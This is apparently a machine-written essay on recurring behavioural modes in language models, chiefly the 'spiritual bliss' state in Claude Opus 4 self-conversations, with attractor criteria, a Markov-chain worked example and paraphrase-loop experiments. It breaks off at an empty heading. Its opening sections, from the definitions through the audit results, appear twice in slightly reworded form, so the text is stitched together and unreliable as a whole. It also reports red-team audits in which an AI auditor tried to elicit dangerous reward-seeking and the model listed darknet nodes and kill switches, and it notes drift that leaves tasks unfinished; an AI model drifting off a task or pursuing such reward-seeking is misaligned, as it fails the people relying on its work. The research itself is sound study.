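# Mapping the stable behavioural modes of language models

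## Stable behavioural modes and the first documented case

A behavioural mode of a language model is a recognisable pattern of style, topic or conduct that the model enters repeatedly and stays in for many turns. Modes are easiest to see in long conversations without a fixed task, especially between two copies of the same model with no person taking part. Some pairs drift into mystical language, some draft ever more detailed planning documents, and others keep exchanging farewells without ending the conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2025), the safety report released with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, gives the first detailed account from a developer. It describes a state in Claude Opus 4 that the company named the "spiritual bliss" attractor.

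### How a chat model writes a conversation

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. When the model produces a marker for the end of its reply, the software stops and waits for the next message. Because each draw is random, two runs from the same starting text can diverge within a sentence.

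A model's context is the text it takes as input when it writes a reply. In a chat, this is usually the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation) followed by the messages so far. Anything in the context can influence the next reply, but it doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers inside the model that hold what it has learned. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) distinguishes system prompts and conversations, which act in context, from training, which changes the weights.

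Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text across a huge collection of documents, becoming a base model that will continue almost any document in the style in which it began. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used human feedback, training on selected character traits, and Constitutional AI, a method that steers the model by written principles. In an account that Lopez-Sola and colleagues summarise, pretraining teaches a model a range of characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The Assistant has habits such as warmth, curiosity and a readiness to agree. These habits tend to stay small in conversation with a person, because the person keeps introducing new material, such as a bug to fix, a complaint or a change of subject.

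In self-interaction, two instances of the same model talk to each other, and no outside input arrives after the opening message. Each instance receives the other's replies as if a user had typed them. When one reply leans slightly towards a theme, the next builds on it and adds a lean of its own. As an illustration, if each reply carried ten per cent more of a theme than the message before it, thirty replies would multiply the theme about seventeenfold. Real conversations need not grow this smoothly, but a tendency too faint to notice in one answer could take over a long exchange in this way. The blogger Scott Alexander made this argument about Claude in Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*. He compared Claude to image generators, where a bias that is nearly invisible in a single picture grows into caricature when the generator repeatedly works from its own output.

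### Attractors, basins and related terms

"Mode" is the least committal word for such a pattern. It means only that the pattern recurs and lasts, as when a colleague's lunch conversations always end up on house prices and stay there, wherever they start. The word doesn't imply any particular cause, or any prediction about what would happen if someone changed the subject.

An attractor is a stronger notion from the mathematics of dynamical systems, which studies things that change over time according to a rule. It is a set of states that a system moves towards from nearby states and returns to after small disturbances, as a marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back when nudged. The basin of an attractor is the set of all starting points that lead to it.

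An attractor can be a limit cycle, a stable pattern that keeps alternating between the same few states. In a room with a thermostat, the temperature rises until the heating cuts out, falls until the heating comes back on, and rises again. If someone opens a window for a minute, the same swing soon resumes. Language models can produce a limit cycle in a very simple setup. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Wang and colleagues in which a model paraphrased a text, then repeatedly paraphrased its own output. The output converged on a cycle of period two, alternating between two forms. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the self-reinforcing nature of next-token prediction.

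A metastable state is stable for a long time but not forever, like snow that lies on a pitched roof for weeks and then slides off in an afternoon. A conversation would be metastable if it stayed in one mode for a hundred turns and then left it without any outside push. Anyone who stopped reading at turn 80 would have thought the mode was permanent.

Writers on language models use "attractor" and "basin" more loosely than mathematicians do. Ko and Geiping define attractors as "topic-independent stable sets of behaviors which conversations settle into", and say the term is an analogy. They use "basin" for the region where a model's conversations end, whereas in mathematics it is the region from which they start. The difference matters because the mathematical sense implies a test, which is to push the conversation off course and see whether it comes back. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive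 LLM Loops* (2026) warns that a cluster of outputs that looks stable when undisturbed may be a real candidate for a basin, but may also be an accident of random sampling or of the prompt template. "Mode" is therefore the safer word for behaviour that has not been tested for return.

### The "spiritual bliss" experiments

The Claude Opus 4 finding came out of a welfare assessment, an early attempt to learn whether the model has preferences or states that might matter morally. For the assessment, Anthropic connected two instances of the model and gave them minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom" or "Feel free to pursue whatever you want". The published word counts cover 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long. Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, and Kyle Fish, who works there on model welfare, discussed the finding in *Claude Finds God*, a magazine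 interview from July 2025. Both had seen similar transcripts online and assumed that producing them took a lot of clever prompting. Fish had designed his experiments to lead the model as little as possible, and the pattern still appeared.

The conversations moved through recognisable phases. After greetings, the two instances quickly turned to consciousness, self-awareness and their own existence, in a tone that Anthropic describes as universally enthusiastic and warm. Some pairs also wrote stories together or discussed how AI systems communicate. The instances then thanked each other profusely and began to use spiritual, metaphysical or poetic language. By turn 30, most of the conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, messages made of emoji, or empty messages. They drew more on Buddhism and other Eastern traditions, but almost never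 mentioned supernatural beings.

One transcript that Anthropic presents as representative opens with a polite proposal to compare experiences as AI models. By the middle, the instances are writing about "consciousness celebrating its own inexhaustible creativity". It ends with a folded-hands emoji, the word "Namaste", and the stage direction "[Perfect stillness]". In longer runs, Bowman says, the tone goes from manic to peaceful to nearly empty, with many blank turns and then perhaps a single candle emoji. A simple feedback loop does not easily explain this, since it would seem to predict more and more mania. Fish was also struck by this, because a loop that merely amplified the opening theme should have produced ever deeper philosophy. The cause was still uncertain when they spoke, and later work on model internals investigates it.

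Anthropic counted words and emoji across the 200 conversations. A selection:

| Word or emoji | Share of conversations | Average uses per conversation | Most uses in one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| consciousness | 100% | 95.7 | 553 |
| dance | 99% | 60.0 | 531 |
| eternal | 99.5% | 53.8 | 342 |
| love | 95% | 52.8 | 411 |
| 💫 (dizzy star) | 65.5% | 29.5 | 511 |
| 🙏 (folded hands) | 42.5% | 13.1 | 136 |
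| 🕉 (om) | 32% | 10.6 | 180 |
| 🌀 (spiral) | 16.5% | 15.0 | 2,725 |

The spiral's maximum is so high that Anthropic added a note to say it is not a typing error. It also distorts the average. Fifteen uses per conversation over 200 conversations makes 3,000 spirals, but roughly nine-tenths of them came from one conversation, and 167 conversations contained none. The share of conversations containing a term is therefore more informative than the average. But the share is also hard to interpret, because a word such as "consciousness" belongs to the philosophical phase as much as to the mystical one, and Anthropic included no ordinary conversations for comparison.

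### How often it happened

The figure of 90 to 100 per cent has been widely repeated, but its meaning has changed. In Anthropic's card, it is the share of conversations that turned quickly to consciousness and existence. The card reports only that "most" reached the later spiritual phase by turn 30. Ko and Geiping misapply the figure to the whole progression, writing that the instances pass through it to its symbolic end in upward of 90 per cent of conversations. The forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* makes the same mistake, putting the share that reach the bliss state at about 100 per cent.

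The true share may still be high. Fish recalled that "basically all" of the conversations in his first batch moved from philosophy to gratitude and then to something like the bliss state. The emoji counts suggest a lower share, since no single emoji appears in more than about two-thirds of the 200 conversations, though a conversation can be mystical without emoji. The published evidence supports no claim stronger than "most".

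### Runs with a task or a hostile start

This behaviour also appeared in Anthropic's automated audits, where it was more surprising than in free conversation, which might seem to invite it. In these audits, an AI auditor plays a human user and tries to get the model under test to behave badly. The auditor can write the model's system prompt, insert text into its replies, invent tools and fake their output, or rewind the conversation and try a different approach. Researchers started the audits from 207 written instructions. Most conversations ran to 32 turns, and some to 100.

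Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 entered the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of interactions where it had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. In one example, the auditor was trying to elicit dangerous reward-seeking. Early on, the model was listing darknet nodes, cryptocurrency mixing and biometric kill switches. By the middle, it was describing the system's purpose as helping people grow until control became unnecessary. It finished with the characters for "one", "nothing" and "emptiness" and a title of the Buddha. Luisa Rodriguez, summarising her interview with Fish, also notes that the state appeared "even in initially adversarial interactions".

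Very different openings led to the same behaviour, which is the best evidence in this case for what dynamical systems theory calls a wide basin. I would be cautious about applying the 13 per cent figure to human users, though.

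## Stable behavioural modes and the first documented case

A behavioural mode of a language model is a recognisable pattern of style, topic or conduct that the model enters repeatedly and stays in for many turns. Modes are easiest to see in long conversations without a fixed task, especially when two copies of one model write to each other with no person taking part. Some pairs drift into mystical language. Others draft ever more detailed planning documents or keep exchanging farewells. The first detailed account from a developer is in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the safety report published with the models in May 2025. It describes a state in Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic named the "spiritual bliss" attractor.

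### How a chat model writes a conversation

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the model produces a marker for the end of its reply. The software then waits for the next message. Because each draw is random, two runs from the same starting text can diverge within a sentence.

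A model's context is the text available to it when it writes. In a chat, this is usually the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) followed by the messages so far. Anything in the context can influence the next reply, but it does not change the model itself. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) distinguishes system prompts and conversations, which act in context, from training, which changes the weights, the numbers inside the model that hold what it has learned.

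In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text across a huge collection of documents. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any document in the same manner as it began. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used human feedback, Constitutional AI, which steers the model by written principles, and training on selected character traits. Lopez-Sola and colleagues summarise an account in which pretraining teaches a model a range of characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The Assistant has habits such as warmth, curiosity and a readiness to agree. These habits tend to stay mild when the model is talking to a person, because the person keeps introducing something new, such as a bug to fix, a complaint or a change of subject.

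In self-interaction, a conversation between two instances of the same model, no outside text arrives after the opening message. Each instance receives the other's replies as if a user had typed them. When one reply leans slightly towards a theme, the next builds on it and adds a lean of its own. For illustration, if each reply carried ten per cent more of a theme than the message before it, thirty replies would multiply the theme about seventeenfold. Real conversations may not grow so steadily, but the arithmetic shows how a tendency too faint to notice in one answer could take over a long exchange. Scott Alexander made this argument about Claude in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He compared it to what happens when an image generator works repeatedly from its own output, and a bias that is nearly invisible in a single picture grows into caricature.

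### Attractors, basins and related terms

"Mode" is the most neutral term for such a pattern, because it means only that the pattern recurs and lasts. For example, a colleague might always end up talking about house prices at lunch, wherever the conversation starts, and stay on them for the rest of the meal. Calling this a mode doesn't explain why it happens or predict what would happen if somebody changed the subject.

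An attractor is a stronger notion, taken from the mathematics of dynamical systems, which change over time according to a rule. It is a set of states that a system moves towards from nearby states and returns to after small disturbances, as a marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back when nudged. The basin of an attractor is the set of all starting points that lead to it.

Some attractors are limit cycles, stable patterns in which a system keeps alternating between the same few states. In a room with a thermostat, for example, the temperature rises until the heating cuts out, falls until the heating comes back on, and rises again. If someone opens a window for a minute, the same swing soon resumes. Language models can produce a limit cycle in a very simple setup. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Wang and colleagues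 in which a model paraphrased a text, then repeatedly paraphrased its own output. The output converged on a cycle of period two, alternating between two forms. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the self-reinforcing nature of next-token prediction.

Metastable means stable for a long time but not forever. For example, a conversation might stay in one mode for a hundred turns and then leave it without any outside push. Someone who stopped reading at turn 80 would think the mode was permanent.

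Writers on language models use "attractor" and "basin" more loosely than mathematicians do. Ko and Geiping use "attractors" to mean "topic-independent stable sets of behaviors which conversations settle into", and they acknowledge that the term is an analogy. They also use "basins" for the regions where a model's conversations end, whereas a basin in mathematics is the region from which they start. The difference matters because the mathematical sense comes with a test, which is to push the conversation off course and see whether it comes back. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) warns that a cluster of outputs that looks stable when undisturbed can come from random sampling or the prompt template as well as from a real basin. "Mode" is therefore the safer word for behaviour that has not been tested in this way.

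### The "spiritual bliss" experiments

The Claude Opus 4 finding came from a welfare assessment, an early attempt to learn whether the model has preferences or states that might matter morally. Anthropic connected two instances of the model and gave them minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom" or "Feel free to pursue whatever you want". The published word counts cover 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long. Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, and Kyle Fish, who works there on model welfare, describe how they came across the pattern in *Claude Finds God*, a magazine interview from July 2025. Both had seen similar transcripts online and assumed that producing them took special prompting. Fish had designed his experiments to lead the model as little as possible, and the pattern still appeared.

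The conversations moved through recognisable phases. After greetings, the two instances quickly turned to consciousness, self-awareness and the nature of their own existence, in a tone that Anthropic describes as universally enthusiastic and warm. Some also discussed how AI systems communicate, or wrote stories together. The instances then thanked each other profusely and began using spiritual, metaphysical or poetic language. By turn 30, most of the conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words and messages made of emoji or empty space. The themes leaned towards Buddhism and other Eastern traditions, but the instances almost never mentioned supernatural beings.

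One transcript that Anthropic presents as representative opens with a polite proposal to compare experiences as AI models. By the middle, the instances are writing about "consciousness celebrating its own inexhaustible creativity". It ends with a folded-hands emoji, the word "Namaste", and the stage direction "[Perfect stillness]". According to Bowman, the tone in longer runs goes from manic to peaceful to nearly empty, with many blank turns and then perhaps a single candle emoji. A simple feedback loop would seem to produce more and more mania instead. Fish similarly argued that if the loop had merely amplified the opening theme, the conversations should have become ever deeper philosophy. The cause was still uncertain when they spoke.

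Anthropic counted words and emoji across the 200 conversations. A selection:

| Word or emoji | Share of conversations | Average uses per conversation | Most uses in one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| consciousness | 100% | 95.7 | 553 |
| dance | 99% | 60.0 | 531 |
| eternal | 99.5% | 53.8 | 342 |
| love | 95% | 52.8 | 411 |
| 💫 (dizzy star) | 65.5% | 29.5 | 511 |
| 🙏 (folded hands) | 42.5% | 13.1 | 136 |
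| 🕉 (om) | 32% | 10.6 | 180 |
| 🌀 (spiral) | 16.5% | 15.0 | 2,725 |

The spiral's maximum is so high that Anthropic added a note confirming it is not a typo. It also distorts the average. Fifteen uses per conversation over 200 conversations makes 3,000 spirals, but roughly nine-tenths of them came from one conversation, and 167 conversations contained none. The share of conversations is therefore a more informative column than the average. It still has limits, because a word such as "consciousness" belongs to the philosophical phase as much as to the mystical one, and there are no counts from ordinary conversations for comparison.

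### How often it happened

The figure of 90 to 100 per cent is widely cited, but two later accounts apply it to the wrong phase of the conversations. In the card, Anthropic used it for the conversations that turned quickly to consciousness and existence, and reported only that "most" had reached the later spiritual phase by turn 30. Ko and Geiping write that the instances go through the whole progression, to its symbolic end, in more than 90 per cent of conversations. The forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* puts the share that reach the bliss state at about 100 per cent.

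The card's evidence supports no claim stronger than "most", though the true share may still be high. Fish recalled that "basically all" of the conversations in an early batch moved from philosophy to gratitude and then to something like the bliss state. The emoji counts fit a lower share, since no emoji in Anthropic's list appears in more than about two-thirds of the conversations, but a conversation can be mystical without emoji.

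### Runs with a task or a hostile start

The cases from Anthropic's automated audits were more surprising than those from free conversation, which might seem to invite such behaviour. In these audits, an AI auditor plays a human user and tries to draw bad behaviour out of the model under test. The auditor can write a system prompt for its target, put words into the target's replies, invent tools and fake their output, or rewind the conversation and try a different approach. Researchers started these audits from 207 written instructions. Most conversations ran to 32 turns, and some to 100.

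Anthropic reports that the model entered the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of these interactions, where it had a specific and sometimes harmful task or role. In one example, the auditor was trying to elicit dangerous reward-seeking. Early on, Claude Opus 4 listed darknet nodes, cryptocurrency mixing and biometric kill switches. By the middle, it wrote that the system had only ever meant to help them grow until control became unnecessary. It finished with the characters for "one", "nothing" and "emptiness" and a title of the Buddha. The interviewer Luisa Rodriguez, summarising a conversation with Fish, also notes that the state appeared "even in initially adversarial interactions".

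Conversations with very different openings ended in the same state, which is the best evidence in this case for what dynamical systems theory calls a wide basin. The 13 per cent figure is hard to apply to human users, though, because the auditor was itself a Claude-based agent, so both sides of the conversation may have had the same leaning. Some of the 207 instructions also simply asked the auditor and target to talk freely as AI systems, and Anthropic does not report how much those runs contributed to the figure.

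Bowman says that a prompt which steers the conversation towards something else will prevent the bliss state. If the prompt only supplies a topic, the two instances discuss it until they reach a natural stopping point, thank each other, and then enter the bliss state. He also tried to provoke a different pattern, the mixture of apocalyptic prophecy and computer-terminal imagery seen in the online experiments known as the "infinite backrooms". He got almost none of it, and the bliss state kept appearing.

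### What happened when the models could stop

In a variant of the free conversations, Anthropic let the instances end the interaction at any time. The instances did so early, after about seven turns on average. The conversations still included philosophy and gratitude, but typically came to a natural close before any spiritual exploration, emoji exchange or "silence".

When the models can end a conversation, they tend to do so at the natural stopping point Bowman describes. In the 30-turn runs, the software kept asking for replies after there was little left to discuss, and the mystical phase filled those extra turns. It is therefore fairer to say that two instances of Claude Opus 4 usually drift into spiritual language *if the set-up obliges them to continue*. Fish suggested that the models might prefer to avoid the mystical phase, and added that several other explanations would fit. The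 early endings don't show which explanation is right, but they do show that a rule as simple as whether the models can end a conversation can determine whether a mode appears at all.

Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 4 the transcripts, explained the experiment and asked for an interpretation. The model consistently expressed wonder and described the conversations as joyous states that might be a form of wellbeing, if any experience was present. This is weak evidence about the cause, since the commentary came from the same model with the same leanings.

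### An oddity or one of many

After describing the bliss state, Anthropic wrote that it had "not observed any other comparable states." This left open whether the state was peculiar to the Claude family, where the company had seen it before in other models, or was the most conspicuous of a larger set that nobody had yet looked for systematically.

Bowman's failure to produce the backrooms pattern supports the first reading, as does the absence of any rival state across a range of audit instructions. But the welfare assessment covered only one model, and the feedback argument isn't specific to mysticism. Any small, steady tendency should produce a stable state through the same feedback, and another developer's post-training would presumably leave a different tendency. Fish allowed that other patterns might be present in Claude, with this one "subtly stronger than the rest of them". Later observations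 suggest that there are more such states. The forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes copies of GPT 5.2 that settle into engineering and draft successive versions of a "Growth Contract". The bliss state may also not be unique to Claude, since Lopez-Sola and colleagues report that several of the models they tested converge on it.

If there is such a set, a map of it would list each model's modes, how often runs reach them, from which starting points, and how stable they are. The most direct use of the map is to predict long runs. Someone who leaves two agents working overnight would want to know which mode that pair tends to be in by turn 50. If the audit that drifted from kill switches to Buddhist titles had used a legitimate task instead of a harmful one, the same drift would have left the job unfinished. Ko and Geiping name monitoring as another use. A human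 or automated supervisor who knows that effusive thanks often precede the bliss state can intervene when the thanks appear, which is easier than watching for anything strange.

A map would also let developers compare versions of a model. Anthropic has already done this in its later system card for Claude Mythos Preview, using 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. The bliss ending appeared in 32 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from models of the 4.5 generation onwards. Such a comparison depends on how the ending is defined. Anthropic described it there as long runs of all-capitals affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, which is narrower than the "cosmic unity" of the first card, so the 32 per cent cannot be compared directly with the "most" reported for Claude Opus 4.

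## Deciding what counts as a stable mode

Researchers cataloguing modes across many models need to set their criteria before they read the transcripts, and each criterion must be one that a candidate mode could fail.

### Five criteria

Neuroscientists have a similar problem, because a group of nerve cells can keep up the same activity for many reasons. *A spiral attractor network drives rhythmic locomotion* sets three conditions for treating such activity as an attractor. The activity should quickly reach a limited region of its possible states and stay there, reach the same region every time experimenters evoke the activity, and return there after a disturbance.

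Return is the hardest to establish. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* reports activity that persisted without input, as an attractor's would, but adds that a definitive test requires disturbing the neurons. *Preverbal trauma as a history-dependent response architecture* describes such an experiment, in which researchers used light to push the activity off course and it returned. Staying put is weaker evidence. A conversation may stay in a mode only because nothing disturbs it, just as a marble on a flat table stays where it is but won't roll back if nudged.

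Identifying a stable mode in a language model requires two more criteria. The mode should appear after unrelated opening messages, since a conversation about grief may stay on grief only because it began there. It should also be distinguishable from the other modes in the catalogue, which could otherwise list one pattern twice under different names.

| Criterion | A candidate fails if | What a pass allows researchers to claim |
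|---|---|---|
| Recurrence across runs | it appears once and not in repeats of the same setup | The model has this tendency in this setup, at a measured rate |
| Independence from topic | it appears only after openings that already contain its theme | The pattern comes from the model or the setup, not from the opening topic |
| Long dwell time | conversations leave it as quickly as they leave ordinary talk | A conversation in this mode will probably stay there for about so many turns |
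| Return after disturbance | conversations pushed out of it come back no more often than chance would bring them | It is an attractor for disturbances of that kind and size |
| Distinctness from other modes | readers or software cannot reliably tell its transcripts from those of another mode | It deserves its own entry in the catalogue |

A mode can be recurrent without appearing in every run. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* reports that about 35 per cent of undisturbed pairs of runs from the same start finished in different clusters through random sampling alone, a rate it calls the stochastic floor. A mode that appears in 60 per cent of runs can therefore be real. Its rate is part of the claim, and others can test it by repeating the experiment.

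Ko and Geiping's definition of an attractor includes independence from topic. They ran debates between models on 20 controversial topics and turned each reply into an embedding (a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts). They then subtracted the average embedding for each topic, so that they could compare a model's debates across topics. They also replaced the roles of supporter and opponent with neutral ones, and repeated some of the debates with three random seeds. Each model's conversations still ended in their own recognisable region of the embedding space. This is good evidence for independence from topic and role, but weaker evidence for recurrence, because three repeats of a few settings give only a rough estimate of how often a model ends up in the same region. These checks didn't involve pushing a conversation out of its region, so they don't test whether it would return.

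Dwell time in a mode depends on what counts as leaving it. Suppose two models exchange farewells for 30 turns, spend one turn on a joke, and then exchange farewells for another 30. A researcher could record one visit of 61 turns or two visits of 30, so the average dwell time could be 61 turns or 30. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as leaving before they measure dwell time.

By these criteria, the bliss state in Claude Opus 4 is well supported as a mode but is only a candidate attractor. It recurred in most of Anthropic's free conversations, and it also appeared in audits with unrelated tasks, which is some evidence that it does not depend on topic. But the published runs mostly stopped around turn 30, too early to measure a dwell time, and Anthropic did not report pushing conversations out of the state to see whether they returned.

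### Contexts as states

A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. Snakes and ladders is an example, since a player's next square depends on the current square and the dice, not on the route so far. A language model fits this description exactly if the state is the whole context, because nothing else from the conversation can affect the next token.

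Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) worked this out token by token in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*. The states are all the sequences that fit into the model's context window, the longest text it can take as input. Their toy model has a vocabulary of just 0 and 1 and a window of three tokens, which gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible states. From "01" it can move only to "010" or "011". Once the window is full, the oldest token drops out, so "011" leads to "110" or "111". They estimate that the number of possible transitions for GPT-3 has more than 9,000 digits.

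A chain of that size is too large to study state by state, so researchers group contexts. A mode is one such group, for example all the contexts in which the last few messages are farewells. It is also easier to treat each whole turn as one step. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, a model samples a reply from a distribution that depends on the current context, and a context-update rule then builds the next context from that reply. The rule may append the reply to all the earlier text, as a chat does, or keep only the reply. Both the model and the rule affect how stable a mode is, so a claim about a mode should specify both.

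Grouping contexts is useful when moves within a group are much more common than moves between groups, that is, when dwell times are long. But it loses information. The groups form an exact Markov chain only if every context in a group has the same chances of moving to each of the other groups. A context with fifty farewells may be harder to leave than one with five, even if both count as a farewell loop. Researchers can check for such differences by comparing exit rates early and late in a visit, or after arrivals from different modes.

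### A worked example with three modes

Two imaginary models have conversations with three modes: task talk (T), self-reflection (R) and a farewell loop (F). Each row of the table gives the chance of each mode on the next turn.

| Present mode | T next | R next | F next |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| R | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| F | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 |

The mean dwell time of a mode is one divided by the chance of leaving it on a given turn. That makes 1/0.10 = 10 turns for task talk, 1/0.15 = 6.7 for self-reflection and 1/0.01 = 100 for the farewell loop.

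Suppose every conversation starts in T. After one turn, 90 per cent are still there, 8 per cent are in R and 2 per cent are in F. To find the share in T after two turns, add up the routes that lead there: 0.90 × 0.90 for conversations that stayed, 0.08 × 0.05 for those coming back from R, and 0.02 × 0.01 for those coming back from F. The total is about 81 per cent. Repeating the calculation gives these shares:

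| Turns after the start | T | R | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| 30 | 18% | 12% | 70% |
| 60 | 12% | 7% | 81% |
| Long run | 11% | 6% | 83% |

In the long run, as many conversations enter each mode as leave it, so the shares stop changing. Individual conversations still move between modes. Even the farewell loop, which holds 83 per cent of all conversations, loses 1 per cent of its conversations every turn.

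An experiment that stops at turn 30 overestimates self-reflection's share at about twice its long-run level and underestimates the farewell loop's share by 13 percentage points. Starting some runs in another mode would reveal the problem with little extra work. At turn 30, 85 per cent of conversations that begin in F are in F, compared with 70 per cent of those that begin in T, a gap large enough to show that the shares haven't settled.

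The larger error is to think the farewell loop, F, is permanent. A conversation that enters F at turn 15 has an 86 per cent chance of staying there without a break until turn 30. A 30-turn run spends about 12 turns in F on average, and conversations leave it only about once in every eight runs. A researcher with ten runs would have roughly a three in ten chance of seeing no exits, and could easily conclude that conversations never leave F.

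Averaging only the completed visits would mislead in the opposite direction, because they all last less than 30 turns, while the true mean is 100. It's better to divide the total number of turns spent in F, across all runs, by the number of exits. If the exit rate is constant and there are enough runs, this gives the right mean even though most visits are unfinished.

### Why "attractor" is usually an analogy

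Unlike the marble in its bowl, which never climbs out without a push, a model that samples its tokens at random can leave a mode unprompted. Zekri and colleagues prove that, once the context window is full and old tokens drop out, a language model has a single long-run distribution over contexts, whatever the prompt was. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) states the usual conditions for this in simpler models that predict each token from a fixed number of earlier ones. Every context must be reachable from every other, and the chain must not cycle with a fixed period. Under such conditions no mode lasts for ever, and even the most stable ones are metastable. A model can still get permanently stuck in a mode if the software always takes the most probable token or discards unlikely ones, because some exits then have zero probability.

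A mode that isn't permanent can still last a very long time. Zekri and colleagues trained a toy model on a string of 0s and 1s and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. The chain reached its long-run distribution in 30 steps at temperature 2 and 300 steps at temperature 1, but had not reached it after a million steps at temperature 0.2. Their bound on the speed of convergence also gets weaker as the context window grows. The theorem therefore rules out permanent modes in principle, but we can infer little from it about a 30-turn chat between large models.

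In most chats the context window never fills, so every reply makes the context longer and the same context can't occur twice. A conversation can return only to a group of contexts that someone has chosen to treat as alike. Behaviour within that group may also change as the conversation gets longer, since a farewell loop contains many more farewells for the model to continue at turn 50 than at turn 5.

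When runs are too short to show a model leaving a mode, researchers cannot tell from an undisturbed transcript whether the mode is an attractor or a slow-moving stretch of a random process. To tell the two apart, they can disturb some runs and compare them with undisturbed runs from the same starting point. They need this comparison because some undisturbed runs will also change mode by chance.

### One model rewriting its own text

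The simplest loops give a model an instruction and a text, and feed only the latest output back in. Old versions drop out of the context, so the same state can recur. The two-step paraphrase cycle that Ko and Geiping cite comes from such a loop. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 1,000 human-written English sentences and had each model paraphrase its own latest version for 15 rounds. At each round the software generated ten candidates and kept the most probable. One sentence, about the filibuster in the US Senate, ended up alternating between a version in which the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" and one in which it "acts as a protection".

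To measure the cycle, they calculated the edit distance between each version and the one two rounds earlier. This is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The periodicity score is 1 minus the average distance, so a perfect two-step cycle scores 1. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored 0.86. A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, so the score alone doesn't establish a cycle. Better evidence comes from comparing every round with every other, which showed that even rounds resembled other even rounds and odd rounds resembled other odd ones.

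Wang and colleagues then tried to break the cycle, this time with paragraphs. Switching at random among four prompts did not break it, nor did alternating among four models. Prompting GPT-4o-mini to use more varied grammar lowered its score from 0.80 to 0.67. In another test, they altered 5 per cent of the text after every round. The score was 0.77 without edits, 0.73 with synonyms, 0.66 with random insertions and deletions, and 0.62 with swapped words.

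This is close to a return test, and the cycle partly passes it. But a return test would push the loop once and then leave it alone, whereas these edits were made in every round. After a single push, the loop might go back to its old pair of versions or settle into a new pair, and only the first would be a return to the same cycle. Keeping the most probable candidate also favours repetition, and the cycle weakened when the software picked a candidate at random.

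Their explanation is that paraphrasing is reversible. The previous version is always a valid paraphrase of the current one, and the model already assigns it a high probability. Other reversible tasks behaved similarly, with a score of 0.87 for translating a text back and forth. When they also showed the model the previous version and required the new one to differ from both the previous and current versions, the cycle grew to three steps. Adding one text to the context therefore changed the stable pattern for the same kind of model on the same kind of task.

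Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, ran two loops on the same small model, the 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Both started from the same sentence about music connecting people and ran for 50 rounds. In the loop that settled, the model was told to write a slightly more natural version with the same meaning. In the loop that wandered, it was told to summarise the text and then completely negate the main idea. Tacheny compared the sentences' embeddings on a scale adjusted to match human judgements, where 1 means the same meaning.

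| | Rewriting loop | Negation loop |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the previous sentence | 0.82 to 0.95 | mostly 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Similarity to the starting sentence | settles near 0.75 | mostly below 0.2 |
| Stable clusters | one to five, depending on the settings | none |

Tacheny defines a cluster as a run of consecutive rounds in which each sentence is close to the one before and all of them lie near a common centre, with up to two exceptions in a row allowed. The "attractor" is that centre. The definition is based on how long a loop stays in one area, so a loop can satisfy it without ever leaving that area and returning.

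The number of clusters depended on how far a sentence could lie from the centre of its cluster. The rewriting loop had five clusters under the strictest limit, two under the middle one, and a single cluster covering the whole run under the loosest. Geometry alone can't determine which number of modes is right, so distinctness needs an outside check, such as whether readers can tell the groups apart.

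Tacheny saw no cycling in the rewriting loop, whereas Wang and colleagues found cycles in nearly the same task. This may be because they measured change differently. Wang and colleagues used edit distance, which detects a change of wording. Tacheny used embeddings, which are almost the same for two wordings of one idea, so a text cycling between them would seem to have stopped changing. Tacheny also concludes that the prompt, not the model, controls whether a loop settles. The experiment shows that the prompt can affect this, but not how much the model matters, because it used only one model, one starting sentence and one reported run per prompt. Tacheny acknowledges that 50 rounds prove nothing about the long term.

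### Two models in a repetitive loop

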